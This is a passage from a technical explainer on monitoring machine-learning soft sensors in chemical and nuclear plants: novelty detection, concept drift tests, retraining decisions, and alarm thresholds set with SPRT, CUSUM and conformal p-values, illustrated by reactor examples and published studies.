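The researchers then simulated a perfect novelty detector, which rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one, by using their knowledge of which data set each image came from. Across 54 combinations of data sets and networks, they measured the share of the classifier's errors that this detector would catch. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, which the classifier could not label correctly, the median share was below 93 per cent. It was lower for images altered by blur, brightness or deliberate attack, and in those cases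 the detector also discarded many correct answers. A plant model that outputs a number does not sort its inputs into categories, so the altered images are probably the better comparison.

These percentages depend on how many unfamiliar inputs the test contains. In a plant that rarely leaves its usual range, even a perfect novelty detector could do much worse. If 1 per cent of inputs are unfamiliar, and the model is wrong on all of them and on 2 per cent of the familiar ones, then 10,000 predictions include 100 errors on unfamiliar inputs and 198 on familiar ones. The detector catches only the first group, about a third of the errors. Those may well be the largest errors, but counting errors doesn't measure their size.

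The reactor simulations contain both kinds of mismatch. LADDR missed a larger share of errors in the milder accidents than in the severe ones. In a simpler test by Wang and colleagues, one group of accidents closely resembled the training data, and the network's error exceeded the limit 79 times. A monitor that randomly switched off parts of the network and measured how much the resulting predictions disagreed caught none of these errors, though all were below 5 °C. In a very different group of accidents, the same monitor rejected 98 accurate predictions.

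Chen and colleagues argue that a monitor should reject any prediction without enough training data behind it, even if the prediction turns out to be correct. Wang and colleagues' results support this, because some of their predictions matched the true temperature only by accident, when the predicted trend was wrong. The disagreement is about whether correct predictions on unfamiliar inputs come from luck or generalisation, and a plant often can't tell in advance. The example model is right at a feed of 70 kg/min only if the old formula still holds there, and nobody can know that before running the reactor at that rate and analysing samples.

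This reply is convincing for a model that moves a valve, because an unsupported estimate can cause harm. It is weaker for an advisory tool, because staff may learn to ignore a monitor that rejects a third of the good advice. The reply also does not address errors on familiar inputs.

Guérin and colleagues recommend keeping the methods but judging each monitor by how many of the model's wrong predictions it rejects. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts this standard. Guérin and colleagues also found that a monitor improves slightly if engineers remove the training examples that the model gets wrong before fitting the monitor. For one method, this raised the share of errors caught from 75 to 77 per cent without rejecting noticeably more correct predictions. Engineers at the example reactor could do the same by removing any record for which the model's estimate was too far from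 the laboratory result.

Testing whether a monitor detects a model's wrong predictions is harder in a plant than with labelled photographs, because laboratory results are scarce and don't exist for conditions in which the plant has never run. A simulator can supply the missing values, but only as accurately as it represents the plant. Novelty scores therefore remain useful where nobody can yet measure the model's error.

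The consequences of a wrong output also matter. *Rule-based out-of-distribution detection* (De Bernardi, Narteni and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a graded scale from the European aviation regulator. Green means conditions match the training data. Yellow means they don't, but the output is still accurate. Orange means the output is wrong, but the surrounding conditions keep the system safe. Red means acting on the output could be dangerous. For the reactor, a feed of 70 with a coolant flow of 140 would be yellow if the formula still holds. High feed with low coolant would be red, because unreacted feed builds up. A novelty score alone can't separate yellow from red, so engineers need to work out the consequences for each region outside the training data, at least in simulation.

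By 2026, three of the researchers who raised the objection had helped write the classification by Dario and colleagues. In it, they describe novelty as a rough proxy for error at best, but they keep novelty monitors alongside monitors that check the model's behaviour. Using both seems right for a plant too. In the example reactor, the nearest-record distance would detect a feed of 70 kg/min, and a comparison with laboratory samples would detect errors at ordinary feed rates.

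### The difficulty of many variables

Distances become less informative as the number of variables grows, because the training records spread out and even the nearest one can be far from a new reading. If 10,000 records are spread evenly over the ranges of independent variables, a box around a new reading must cover 1 per cent of each variable's range to hold one record on average when there are two variables. With three variables it must cover 5 per cent of each range, with ten 40 per cent, and with thirty 74 per cent.

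This problem is severe for LADDR. With the input diameters from the loss-of-flow test and a cut-off of 0.5, a reading has to differ from a training record by no more than about 0.5 per cent of the range. Covering two inputs that finely takes roughly 8,000 records, but ten independent inputs would take more than ten billion billion. Engineers would have to choose much wider diameters, which would make the check less precise. Chen and colleagues tested the method on only three variables, including the predicted one, and planned to try more because many training sets have around ten inputs.

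Extra variables can also hide a change in the ones that matter. Suppose a healthy reading normally differs from its nearest record by 0.2 in every scaled variable. With feed and coolant flow alone, the normal distance is 0.28, and the high-feed, low-coolant case is 4.5 times as far away, at 1.27. After engineers add 28 harmless variables, the normal distance is 1.10, and the dangerous case is only 1.5 times as far away, at 1.65. Real plant readings depend on one another, which makes the problem smaller than in these examples but does not remove it.

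Many researchers respond by measuring distance inside the model, using the smaller set of numbers that a neural network calculates just before its output. Guérin and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis distance on these numbers. They reflect the features of the input that were useful in training, which often makes them a better basis for comparison than raw pixels, but they leave out anything the network does not use. A reactor model that has learned −*f* does not use coolant flow, so its internal numbers are the same whether the flow is 120 or 80 kg/min, and a monitor based only on those numbers cannot detect the dangerous case.

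Dividing the raw inputs into small groups of physically related variables and scoring each group separately is safer. In the example, feed, coolant flow and reactor temperature form an obvious group because together they largely determine the heat balance. Each added group adds false alarms, and a combination that is unusual only when variables from two groups are considered together will still go undetected.

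## Detecting that the plant has changed since training

A learned model can become inaccurate even when its inputs still resemble the training data. Suppose the reactor's catalyst ages so that more of the feed turns into a by-product. If the side reaction gives off about as much heat as the main one, the temperature and both flows stay the same, but the product concentration falls by 2 points. The transmitters' readings still match, and novelty scores stay low. The model's estimate doesn't change, so it is now 2 points too high. Because the estimate still matches the target, the controller does nothing and the operators see a normal number.

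Other process changes are easier to see in the data. When deposits form on the cooling surface, the reactor needs more coolant to remove the same heat. A model that uses pump speed as a stand-in for flow becomes inaccurate when technicians fit a pump that delivers more at the same speed.

Machine-learning researchers call this concept drift. If *X* stands for the inputs and *y* for the quantity the model estimates, the distribution of plant records is

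*p*(*X*, *y*) = *p*(*y* | *X*) × *p*(*X*)

*A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes two kinds of drift. "Real" concept drift is a change in *p*(*y* | *X*), which describes the values of *y* that go with given inputs. "Virtual" drift is a change only in *p*(*X*), which describes how often each combination of inputs occurs. Two of the survey's examples are a chemical plant's replacement sensor with a different calibration and a sensor that slowly wears out. These are instrument errors, but they affect the model in the same way as a process change, because the same readings now go with a different true concentration. Detecting concept drift therefore does not show that the process has changed.

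### Comparing estimates with laboratory results

The most direct check is to subtract each laboratory result from the model's estimate. If an operator takes a sample at 8:00 and the result arrives at 14:00, the software must use the estimate from 8:00.

Suppose that in normal operation these errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Smoothing makes a lasting error easier to see:

new average = 0.7 × old average + 0.3 × latest error

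This reduces the noise to about 0.2 points. With daily samples and a limit of 1 point, a sudden error of 2 points raises the average to 0.6 after one sample and 1.02 after two. If the error instead grows by 0.05 points a day, the average passes the limit after about 22 days. (Cumulative-sum tests are another way to detect slow changes.)

The average should keep the sign of each error. *Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors* (2020) points out that the relation between inputs and output can change without raising a model's error rate. For example, a model that used to read 1 point too low at high feed might now read 1 point too high.

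An overall average can also hide an error that occurs only in some conditions. If the model is 2 points too high only at feeds above 58 kg/min, and a tenth of the samples come from there, the average error is 0.2 points. Engineers can keep separate averages for low, middle and high feed, and take extra samples where they have few. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) develops a method for choosing such samples when each result is costly or slow.

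Some detectors don't need a fixed limit. ADWIN (adaptive windowing) keeps a window of past errors and tries different ways of dividing it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance should allow, it reports a change and discards the older part. For values on a scale from 0 to 1, a simple version of the limit is

√(ln(4*N*/*δ*) / 2*n*), with *n* = *ab*/(*a* + *b*)

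where *a* and *b* are the numbers of older and newer values, *N* is their total and *δ* sets the accepted risk of a false alarm.

This limit is very conservative because it assumes little about the errors. Suppose the reactor model's errors can range from −5 to +5 points, so a change of 2 points is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a year of daily samples before the change and *δ* = 0.05, ADWIN would need about 210 more samples to detect it. Versions that use the measured spread of the errors need fewer, but a smoothed error with a fixed limit is probably better for daily samples.

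ADWIN is more useful for signals that arrive every second or minute, though it can be slow there too. *Online Anomaly Detection for Nuclear Power Plants via Hybrid Concept Drift* (2025) tested it on an artificial signal. ADWIN detected half of the changes, and two-thirds of its alarms were false. KSWIN, which compares whole distributions instead of averages, detected 88 per cent of the changes, but half of its alarms were false. The scoring was harsh, since an alarm more than 50 steps late counted as both a miss and a false alarm.

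Another approach detects change using a small number of laboratory results. Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Time to Retrain?*, train a second model on a few recently labelled records and raise an alarm when its outputs start to differ from those of the model in use. On data from the telecoms company Ericsson, this improved precision (the share of alarms that were correct) by 57.1 per cent over an earlier method, with 99 per cent fewer labels. The method sorts inputs into categories, so a plant would have to adapt it for numerical estimates. It also requires experts to label up to about 1 per cent of the data, which for one-minute readings would mean up to about 14 laboratory samples a day.

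Ashraf, Ansar and colleagues (2026), in *From drift to adaptation to the failed ml model*, tried a simple error rule for deciding when to update a model, using records from a 660 MW thermal power plant. Their neural networks estimated the drop in flue-gas pressure across an air preheater from temperatures and oxygen levels. They trained one network on five-day batches of January data and another on eight-day batches. Under the rule, a network was due for an update when its daily error exceeded twice its original test error three times in a row. Both networks met this condition between 7 and 10 April.

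The correlations between the plant's variables had changed since January, which suggests a process change. But the interval between records had also changed, from 10 minutes to 8, and the researchers think this may have contributed. They then updated the networks in three ways and measured the errors over the rest of April. The limit for an update was about 0.076, twice the original test error of about 0.038.

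| Update method | Error with 5-day batches | Error with 8-day batches |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the last layer only | 0.040 | 0.054 |
| Retrain all layers | 0.067 | 0.038 |
| Combine several models | 0.056 | 0.065 |

All six errors were below the limit. The researchers recommend combining models for five-day batches, although retraining only the last layer gave a lower error in their results. A single failure at one plant is weak evidence for ranking the methods, but it shows that a simple rule can detect a failing model in real plant data.

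### Comparing recent inputs with the training data

True values are often unavailable while a model is running. Engineers then use changes in the inputs or predictions as a substitute for measured accuracy, according to *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 papers.

Drift tests compare a batch of recent inputs with the training data, whereas a novelty score is computed for one input at a time. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance compares the two sets of records on one variable. It is the largest gap, over all values *x*, between the share of training records at or below *x* and the share of recent records at or below *x*. Suppose feed rates were spread evenly from 40 to 60 kg/min in training and from 50 to 60 last week. Half of the training records and none of the recent ones are below 50, so the distance is 0.5, even though every recent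 reading is within the training range.

In *SafeML*, Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues (2020) used this distance and several similar ones to build a monitor for classifiers. The monitor collects recent inputs in a buffer and compares them with the training data. The system uses the classifier's output if the distance is small, and switches to another method or alerts a person if it is large. *Keep your Distance* (2022) explains that the user has to choose the distance threshold. A resampling test checks whether the difference could be due to chance.

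The researchers also tried to estimate a classifier's accuracy from these distances. On one artificial problem, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov estimates for four suitable classifiers were within 7 percentage points of their worst true accuracy. A fifth classifier could only draw straight boundaries, which cannot solve that problem. Its true accuracy averaged 59 per cent, but the Kolmogorov-Smirnov estimate was 77 per cent and the estimate from another distance was 99 per cent.

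Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) report in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* that SafeML now has versions for numerical estimates and time series, and that the German specification DIN SPEC 92005 cites it. They combined SafeML with a probabilistic risk model and applied it to a simulated line of automated vehicles, which provides little evidence of how it would perform in a chemical plant.

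These tests can raise alarms about harmless changes. With a large training set and *n* independent recent readings, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance exceeds about 1.36/√*n* by chance in one test out of 20. This threshold is 0.14 for 100 readings and 0.014 for 10,000, about a week of one-minute data. A slight change in the usual feed rate would push the distance above the lower threshold. Successive plant readings are also not independent, which makes false alarms more common. Leest and colleagues found that such tests alert too often unless engineers build in knowledge of what is normal for the system.

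Tests that use only the inputs can also miss a harmful change entirely, which is a more serious problem. In the catalyst example, temperature, feed and coolant flow have the same distributions as before, so the distance is zero apart from noise. A different distance measure would not help, because these tests can detect changes only in *p*(*X*). Adding the model's predictions would not help either, because the model calculates them from the same inputs. Pham and colleagues say that methods without labels cannot reliably detect concept drift when the inputs stay the same. The survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) likewise limits detection without labels to changes in the inputs.

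Input tests can still be useful when process changes usually affect the inputs too. Zhao, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Drift-Aware Online Dynamic Learning for Nonstationary Multivariate Time Series*, studied a Chinese plant that heats fine iron ore to form sinter, a feed material for blast furnaces. Laboratory results for the sinter's composition arrive late. The data covered about seven months in 2,283 two-hour samples.

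One model updates itself when recent inputs differ enough from those at its last update. The difference between these two groups of inputs is measured by the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares all the variables jointly. It is the sum of the average similarity between samples within each group, minus twice the average similarity between samples from different groups. Each group contains five samples, or about ten hours of production. A second check smooths the prediction errors once the laboratory results arrive.

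The researchers tested the models first on shuffled records, which largely removes the effect of changes over time, and then on records in their true time order. The average error of a transformer, a type of neural network, rose from 1.65 per cent on shuffled records to 2.25 per cent in time order. For an older type of network with a memory of recent inputs, it rose from 1.44 to 4.23 per cent. The self-updating model's error rose only from 1.09 to 1.18 per cent. Engineers who validate a model on randomly chosen records will therefore tend to underestimate its error in future use.

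The small percentages make all the models look better than they were, because the sinter's composition varied little. Even the self-updating model explained only 23 per cent of the variation on average. For total iron content, it did worse than always guessing the test-period average.

### Telling the causes apart

Detecting a change does not identify its cause. *Online Anomaly Detection for Nuclear Power Plants via Hybrid Concept Drift* also tested an improved version of ADWIN on a simulated gas-cooled reactor. In one case, an operator wrongly sped up the pump that circulates the helium coolant, and the detector raised 20 alarms. In the other, a helium flow sensor drifted upwards and the controller responded by reducing the real flow. The detector raised 14 alarms, the first at 120 seconds, when the drift began. The plant's ordinary alarm came at 560 seconds, and the reactor tripped at 1,050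 seconds because the helium was too hot. In both cases, the detector's only output was "drift" or "no drift", so an operator could not have told from it whether to slow the pump or distrust the sensor.

Several checks together say more than one. The usual patterns in the example reactor are as follows.

| Cause | Redundant sensors | Residuals | Novelty score | Laboratory error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
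| Sensor drift | One moves away from the others, unless they drift together | Large for the faulty sensor, with some spillover | Usually low at first | Grows with the drift |
| Process change | Agree | Several may shift together, or none | Low, unless the change affects the inputs | Persists under familiar conditions |
| Operation outside the training data | Agree | Small for a sound physical equation, often large for a learned checking model | High until the plant returns to its usual range | Unknown until someone takes a sample there |
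| Plant fault | Usually agree | Often several change suddenly | Often rises within minutes | Usually arrives too late to help |

If transmitters A, B and C all drift together, the only sign may be a lasting difference between the model's predictions and the laboratory results. A process change can produce the same pattern. Staff can distinguish the two with a portable reference thermometer, because its readings will differ from the transmitters' only if the transmitters have drifted. The laboratory results can also be wrong, so staff should have the laboratory analyse a standard of known concentration before they blame the model.

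Deposits on the cooling surface can look like several other problems. Suppose that deposits reduce *k* in the earlier heat-balance equation from 100 to 90 kg/min. The reactor then needs 112.5 kg/min of coolant instead of 100 to remove the same heat at 80 °C. At a feed of 50 kg/min, this combination of temperature and coolant flow is outside the training data, so the novelty score rises. A coolant meter that reads 12.5 per cent too high would give the model the same inputs. So would coolant that enters at 23.3 °C instead of 20 °C, because the reactor would need more of it.

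| Cause of the 112.5 kg/min reading | Coolant inlet | Coolant outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits on the cooling surface | 20 °C | 46.7 °C |
| Coolant meter reading too high | 20 °C | 50 °C |
| Warmer coolant supply | 23.3 °C | 50 °C |

The model does not use either coolant temperature, but together they separate the three causes.

A stuck valve and a deliberate change of operation can also produce the same unusual flows. Comparing the valve's commanded and measured positions usually distinguishes them, and the shift log may too. Leest and colleagues give the example of a website where a single drift alert has three possible explanations, and only records from outside the model can show whether to retrain, repair the data or wait. For the ageing catalyst, a measurement that responds to the by-product would help, such as one from an online analyser on the outlet.

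### When to retrain

Retraining makes sense when the model's predictions keep differing from laboratory results under familiar conditions, staff have ruled out errors in the sensors and the laboratory, and the change will last. If technicians will clean the cooling surface next month, a model retrained on the fouled reactor will be wrong as soon as they finish.

Resetting alarm limits is quicker than retraining, but it may not be enough. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) describes a fault detector that was trained on 2015 data from a water-treatment test plant and did much worse on data from later years. Recalibrating its limits with 2017 data did not solve the problem. The paper takes this as indirect evidence that the plant had changed, and concludes that retraining was the most reliable option.

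*Slack More, Predict Better* (2026) suggests retraining a model daily or weekly for slow drift, or in response to a trigger, such as a measure staying over its limit for several windows in a row. A trigger seems safer for a model that moves a valve, because it gives staff a reason to look for the cause before retraining. A trigger can also start retraining before a plant measurement breaks its limit. In *Real-time optimization with online learning for pressure swing adsorption* (2026), the software does this by adding up unfavourable changes in the measurement, on a process that separates gases by cycling the pressure.

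The same method collects new data by making small random changes to the plant's settings. This could also fix a weakness in the reactor's original data, in which coolant flow always rose and fell with feed flow. Varying the two flows separately, by small, safe amounts, would show how each affects the concentration.

A retrained model needs new validation because its parameters have changed and the old tests no longer show how it behaves. Engineers can't simply reuse the old laboratory results either, since those show how the plant behaved before the change. If engineers retrain the reactor model on a month of data with feeds between 48 and 52 kg/min, they have no evidence that it is accurate at 60 kg/min, even if the old model was. Ashraf and colleagues warn that retraining all of a network's layers increases the risk that it will "forget" earlier operating conditions. The validated range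 should therefore shrink to the conditions staff have tested since the change, and grow again as they test more. Engineers also have to update any novelty monitor or checking model that relies on the old records.

Zong, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation*, try to avoid this work by leaving the validated model unchanged and correcting its output. A language model processes maintenance records and shift logs and classifies the likely problem as a constant sensor error, a scaling error, a hidden change in load, a change in response speed or a change in the output relation. Separate software combines this classification with plant data and any late laboratory results, then applies a limited correction, or returns to the original estimate if the evidence is poor. In tests on a mineral-thickening process and simulated penicillin production,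 the method cut the average error by more than 20 per cent in the main cases of changed conditions.

Zong and colleagues argue that changing a validated model's parameters invalidates its certification. That is a good reason to keep the original model unchanged, but the controller would act on the corrected output, so the correction needs validation too.

### Models that update themselves

A model that learns from every new laboratory result can also learn a sensor's error. Suppose the reactor model's estimate rises by 0.5 points for each degree, and all three transmitters slowly drift until they read 2 °C too low. A fixed model's estimate would become 1 point too low, and the laboratory samples would show it. A self-updating model instead learns to add 1 point. The difference between its estimates and the laboratory results stays near zero, so the error check never raises an alarm.

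The hidden error causes trouble when technicians recalibrate the transmitters, because the estimate suddenly becomes 1 point too high and the controller overcools the reactor. (Online recalibration of sensors can hide a real change in the plant in a similar way.)

Updating the model can also hide how much the plant has changed. After each update triggered by a change in the inputs, Zhao and colleagues' model compares new data with the data from that update, not with the original training set. Many small changes can then take the plant far from its validated range without any single comparison showing the total. When the researchers separately measured the distance from the original data, it rose overall during the test. A plant should keep measuring that distance alongside the model's own comparison.

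It should also keep a frozen copy of the last validated model and run it on the same inputs as the updated one. In the example with drifting transmitters, the frozen and updated estimates would slowly separate until they differed by 1 point. If updates stop once the gap reaches half a point, technicians can check the transmitters while their readings are only 1 °C out.

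## Setting alarm thresholds

Each check described so far produces a number, such as a residual or a novelty score, and raises an alarm when the number passes a limit. Raising the limit reduces false alarms but makes the check miss more real departures from the validated range. Engineers can reduce both kinds of error by basing each decision on more readings, but the alarm then comes later.

### Fixed limits on many signals

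Suppose a plant checks 300 residuals once a second, and each has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 °C, like the reactor's transmitters. With an alarm limit of 0.6 °C in either direction, noise alone would cause about 70,000 false alarms a day. Noise exceeds three standard deviations only 0.27 per cent of the time, but the plant makes 25.9 million checks a day.

| Alarm rule | False alarms from 300 signals | Average time to detect a drift of 0.2 °C |
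|---|---|---|
| One reading beyond 0.6 °C | 70,000 a day | 44 seconds |
| One reading beyond 1.2 °C | One in 20 days | 40 days |
| Three readings in a row beyond 0.6 °C on the same side | One in 8 days | 1 day |

Waiting for several readings in a row is clearly better than doubling the limit, but it still discards information, because a residual of 0.59 °C is treated the same as a residual of zero. *Fault Detection in Nuclear Power Plants Components* treats the choice of alarm level as a statistical problem, balancing false alarms against missed alarms for 46 signals from a reactor coolant pump.

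### The sequential probability ratio test

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test that uses the size of every reading and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Gross and Humenik (1991), in *Sequential Probability Ratio Test for Nuclear Plant Component Surveillance*, applied it to the noise in signals from redundant sensors.

The test compares two hypotheses about a residual *r*. Either the sensor is healthy and the residual averages zero, or the sensor has drifted and the residual averages *M*. If the noise follows a bell-shaped curve with standard deviation *σ*, the probability of a reading near *r* is proportional to exp(−(*r* − *m*)² / 2*σ*²), where *m* is the average. Dividing the probability under drift by the probability without it, and taking the logarithm, gives

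(*r*² − (*r* − *M*)²) / 2*σ*² = (*M*/*σ*²) × (*r* − *M*/2)

The probabilities of independent readings multiply, so their logarithms add, and the software can keep a running sum of the log-likelihood ratio for each new reading. To detect an upward drift of 0.2 °C in transmitter A, with noise of 0.2 °C, it adds 5 × (*r* − 0.1), where *r* is the residual in °C. A residual of 0.3 °C adds 1, and a residual of zero subtracts 0.5. A residual of 0.1 °C leaves the sum unchanged because it is equally likely with or without the drift. A second sum, with the sign of *r* reversed, detects downward drift.

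The limits depend on the accepted probabilities of a false alarm, *α*, and a miss, *β*. Consider all the sequences of readings that end in an alarm when the probability ratio reaches *B*. Each is at least *B* times as probable with drift as without it. Together they have a probability of 1 − *β* with drift and *α* without, so *B* can be at most (1 − *β*)/*α*. The same reasoning gives *β*/(1 − *α*) for the lower limit. With *α* = 0.001 and *β* = 0.01, the software raises an alarm when the sum reaches

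ln(0.99/0.001) = 6.9

and declares the transmitter healthy when the sum falls to ln(0.01/0.999) = −4.6.

Once the drift is present, the average residual is 0.2 °C and the sum rises by 0.5 per reading on average. It ends near 6.9 in 99 per cent of tests and near −4.6 in the rest, an average of 6.8, so the test needs about 6.8/0.5, or 14, independent samples. A test with a fixed number of samples and the same error probabilities would need 30. If the drift to be found is only 0.1 °C, the average step is 0.125 and the test needs about 54 samples. In general, halving the drift quadruples the delay. (These figures ignore the small amount by which the last reading overshoots the limit.)

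The false-alarm probability of 0.001 applies to each test, not to a day or a year. A healthy transmitter passes after about nine samples, and the software then resets the sum to zero and starts a new test. At one sample a minute, this gives about 157 tests a day and a false alarm about every six days. With upward and downward tests on each of 300 signals, the plant would have about 94 false alarms a day.

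The miss probability also applies to a single test, and only for a drift of the chosen size. If the real drift is 0.1 °C but the test is set to detect 0.2 °C, the sum does not tend to rise or fall, and only about 40 per cent of tests end in an alarm. Because the test keeps restarting, it would still detect the drift after about 80 samples on average.

### When successive readings share their noise

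These calculations assume that the noise in each reading is independent of the noise in earlier readings. In plant signals it often isn't, because pumps pulse, liquids slosh and control loops oscillate.

Suppose the noise in the reactor residual changes only every seven seconds, but the software reads it every second. The software then counts a chance value of 0.3 °C seven times, which adds 7 to the sum and is enough to trigger an alarm. Noise reaches that level about 7 per cent of the time, so a test that begins with a new noise value has at least a 7 per cent chance of ending in a false alarm, instead of the intended 0.1 per cent. Reading the signal once every seven seconds would restore the intended rate, but 14 samples would then take 98 seconds instead of 14.

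In *Spectrum-Transformed Sequential Testing Method for Signal Validation Applications*, Gross and Hoyer (1992) measured the effect of correlated noise on false alarms from two healthy neutron detectors at Experimental Breeder Reactor II. They designed the test for a false-alarm rate of 0.01, but the measured rate was 0.073. They then used Fourier analysis to find the eight strongest regular cycles in each signal and subtracted them, which lowered the rate to 0.009. Correlated noise also increased missed alarms, and subtracting the cycles corrected this too in their simulations of subtle faults.

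The filter made all 13 plant signals examined more random, but 12 still failed a statistical test for pure random noise. A slow drift can also resemble part of a slow cycle, so the filter may remove it. Engineers should check for this by adding artificial drifts to their own records.

The NRC review suggests a simpler correction. Engineers run the test on healthy records and adjust *M* until the false-alarm rate is close to the intended one. This needs no model of the correlation, but engineers have to accept whatever size of drift the adjusted test can detect.

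A residual can also be wrong for reasons other than noise. Boechat, Moreno and Haramura (2012), in *On-line calibration monitoring system based on data-driven model for oil well sensors*, simulated growing drifts in three of an oil well's four pressure sensors. A kernel regression model with a sequential test detected one of the drifts about 44 hours after it began, but it also raised a false alarm on the fourth sensor, which was sound. Spillover from the drifting sensors probably caused the false alarm, and *α* accounts only for false alarms that arise by chance.

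A filter that estimated each drift and subtracted it from the readings removed the false alarm, but it also roughly tripled the model's mean squared error on healthy data. The researchers warn that the filter's own bias can appear as drift.

### The cumulative-sum test

A plant that watches its sensors continuously has no use for a test that keeps declaring them healthy. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, drops the lower limit and stops the sum from falling below zero:

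new sum = max(0, old sum + 5 × (*r* − 0.1))

A long healthy period therefore builds up no credit that a later drift would have to cancel.

Engineers describe this test by its average run length, the average number of readings before an alarm. It should be long for a healthy sensor and short for a drifting one. When the drift is as large as the noise, as here, an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives, for an alarm limit *h* and *b* = *h* + 1.17,

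healthy run length = 2 × (e^*b* − *b* − 1)

drifting run length = 2 × (*b* − 1)

The time between false alarms grows exponentially with the limit, while the detection delay grows only in proportion to it. Raising the limit can therefore make false alarms much rarer while adding little delay, as these figures for one independent reading a minute show.

| Alarm limit | Average time between false alarms, one test | Average delay for a drift of 0.2 °C |
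|---|---|---|
| 6.9 | 4.4 days | 14 minutes |
| 11.3 | 1 year | 23 minutes |
| 13.8 | 11.5 years | 28 minutes |

The last row would suit the plant with 300 signals. With two tests on each, it gives one false alarm a week in total.

If the noise were independent from second to second, a CUSUM on once-a-second readings could detect the drift in about 36 seconds instead of a day, with the same false alarm rate as the three-in-a-row rule (one in eight days).

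When the average run length is a year, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is 63 per cent, because false alarms arrive at random. The average run length is also very sensitive to the noise estimate. If the true standard deviation is 0.25 °C instead of 0.2 °C, the test in the middle row gives a false alarm about every eight days instead of once a year.

### Conformal p-values

Novelty scores rarely follow a bell-shaped curve, so engineers may have no formula for how often a healthy plant exceeds a given score. Conformal methods replace the formula with a ranking among the scores of held-back healthy records (the calibration set), much as the density check on the validated range did. With *n* such scores, the p-value of a new one is

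*p* = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (*n* + 1)

If 4 of 999 calibration scores are at least as high as the new score, *p* is 5/1,000, or 0.005. When the new record comes from the same conditions as the calibration records, the chance of a p-value of 0.005 or less is at most 0.5 per cent, whatever the distribution of the scores. With *n* calibration records, the p-value is always at least 1/(*n* + 1), so 99 records cannot support a false-alarm rate below 1 per cent.

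The software can accumulate evidence over time by turning each p-value into a factor that averages 1 when the plant is healthy, and multiplying the factors together. One such factor is 0.5/√*p*, which is 5 for a p-value of 0.01 and 0.5 for a p-value of 1. Five successive readings with *p* = 0.01 give a product of 3,125. If the plant is healthy and the p-values are independent, the chance that the product ever reaches 1,000 is at most one in 1,000.

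The product tends to shrink while the plant is healthy, a weakness that CUSUM avoids. After 100 ordinary readings, it typically needs 12 readings with *p* = 0.01 just to return to 1. In *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Koutsoukos feeds such products into a cumulative sum in one version of a monitor for autonomous vehicles. That version generates several reconstructions of each camera image and calculates a p-value for each reconstruction, so the factors don't depend on how closely one image resembles the next.

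Another version multiplies p-values from successive inputs. Because these are correlated, the product can keep growing even under normal conditions. Koutsoukos limits the growth by using only a short sliding window of recent inputs. This works if readings arrive much faster than the system changes, so that they differ mainly by noise. However, the p-values may no longer be independent, so engineers have to set the alarm limit by experiment, and the one-in-1,000 guarantee no longer holds.

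### SCOPE and the false rejection of known accidents

Another way to deal with correlation is to calibrate on whole events instead of single readings. Aseeri (2026), in *Safety-Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Prediction via Contrastive Embeddings for Safety-Critical Systems*, does this in a system called SCOPE, which diagnoses simulated nuclear accidents and rejects those of an unfamiliar type. (It is unrelated to *SCOPE* (2026), a method for language-model services that combines a conformal threshold with evidence accumulated over time.)

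SCOPE is trained on four families of accident: loss of coolant, a ruptured steam-generator tube, a broken steam line and a broken feedwater line. A neural network converts each five-minute window of sensor readings into 32 numbers, and training places windows from the same family close together. The novelty score is the distance from a new window to its fifth-nearest training window. Each run is one simulated accident from start to finish, and its score is the highest score of any window in it.

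Each run contributes only its highest score, so the correlation between overlapping windows doesn't matter. Aseeri calculated this score for 142 runs of known accidents that the network had not trained on. To reject at most 5 per cent of known accidents, the conformal rule sets the threshold at the seventh-highest of these scores. Aseeri added a safety margin by dividing the target rate by about 1.5, which moves the threshold to roughly the fourth-highest score.

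The test used 143 further runs of known accidents and 482 runs from five families that were new to SCOPE. The results are averages over five repetitions with different random starting points.

| Target for false rejections | Known accidents rejected | Unknown accidents rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, with margin | 0% | 0% |
| 1%, without margin | 1.0% | 63% |
| 5%, with margin | 3.8% | 81% |
| 10%, with margin | 6.2% | 83% |

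In the first row, 142 runs were too few to support such a low rate, so the threshold became infinite and SCOPE accepted everything. A monitor with an infinite threshold would raise no false alarms, but it would be useless because it would also miss every real departure from the validated range.

SCOPE caught nearly every run in four of the unknown families, typically at about 290 seconds, when the first window is complete. In the fifth family, the neutron-absorbing boron in the cooling water slowly becomes diluted. SCOPE caught an average of 8.8 per cent of these runs, with a standard deviation of 19.7 points across five repetitions. That average and spread are possible only if four of the five results were close to zero, so four of the five trained versions missed almost every dilution accident. Aseeri also withheld each of the four known families in turn. SCOPE then rejected almost every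 run from three of them but only 36 per cent of steam-line breaks, which resemble other accidents it was trained on.

The conformal rule limits false rejections only if future runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning that all the runs could have been drawn from the same collection in any order. Aseeri notes that sensor drift, recalibration, ageing equipment and operators' actions can break this condition in a real plant. The safety margin allows for mild departures from exchangeability, but without a theoretical guarantee, and Aseeri recommends recalibrating regularly on recent runs from the plant.

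Even when the condition holds, the 5 per cent limit applies only on average over the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. Without the margin, a threshold from one set of 142 runs has about a 43 per cent chance of rejecting more than 5 per cent of future known accidents. Using the fourth-highest score cuts that chance to about 7 per cent, which seems a good reason to keep the margin.

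The rule places no limit on misses, because the calibration uses only known accidents. Its 5 per cent limit held while most versions of SCOPE missed nearly every dilution accident. The sequential probability ratio test does include a miss probability, but only for a drift that engineers specify in advance.

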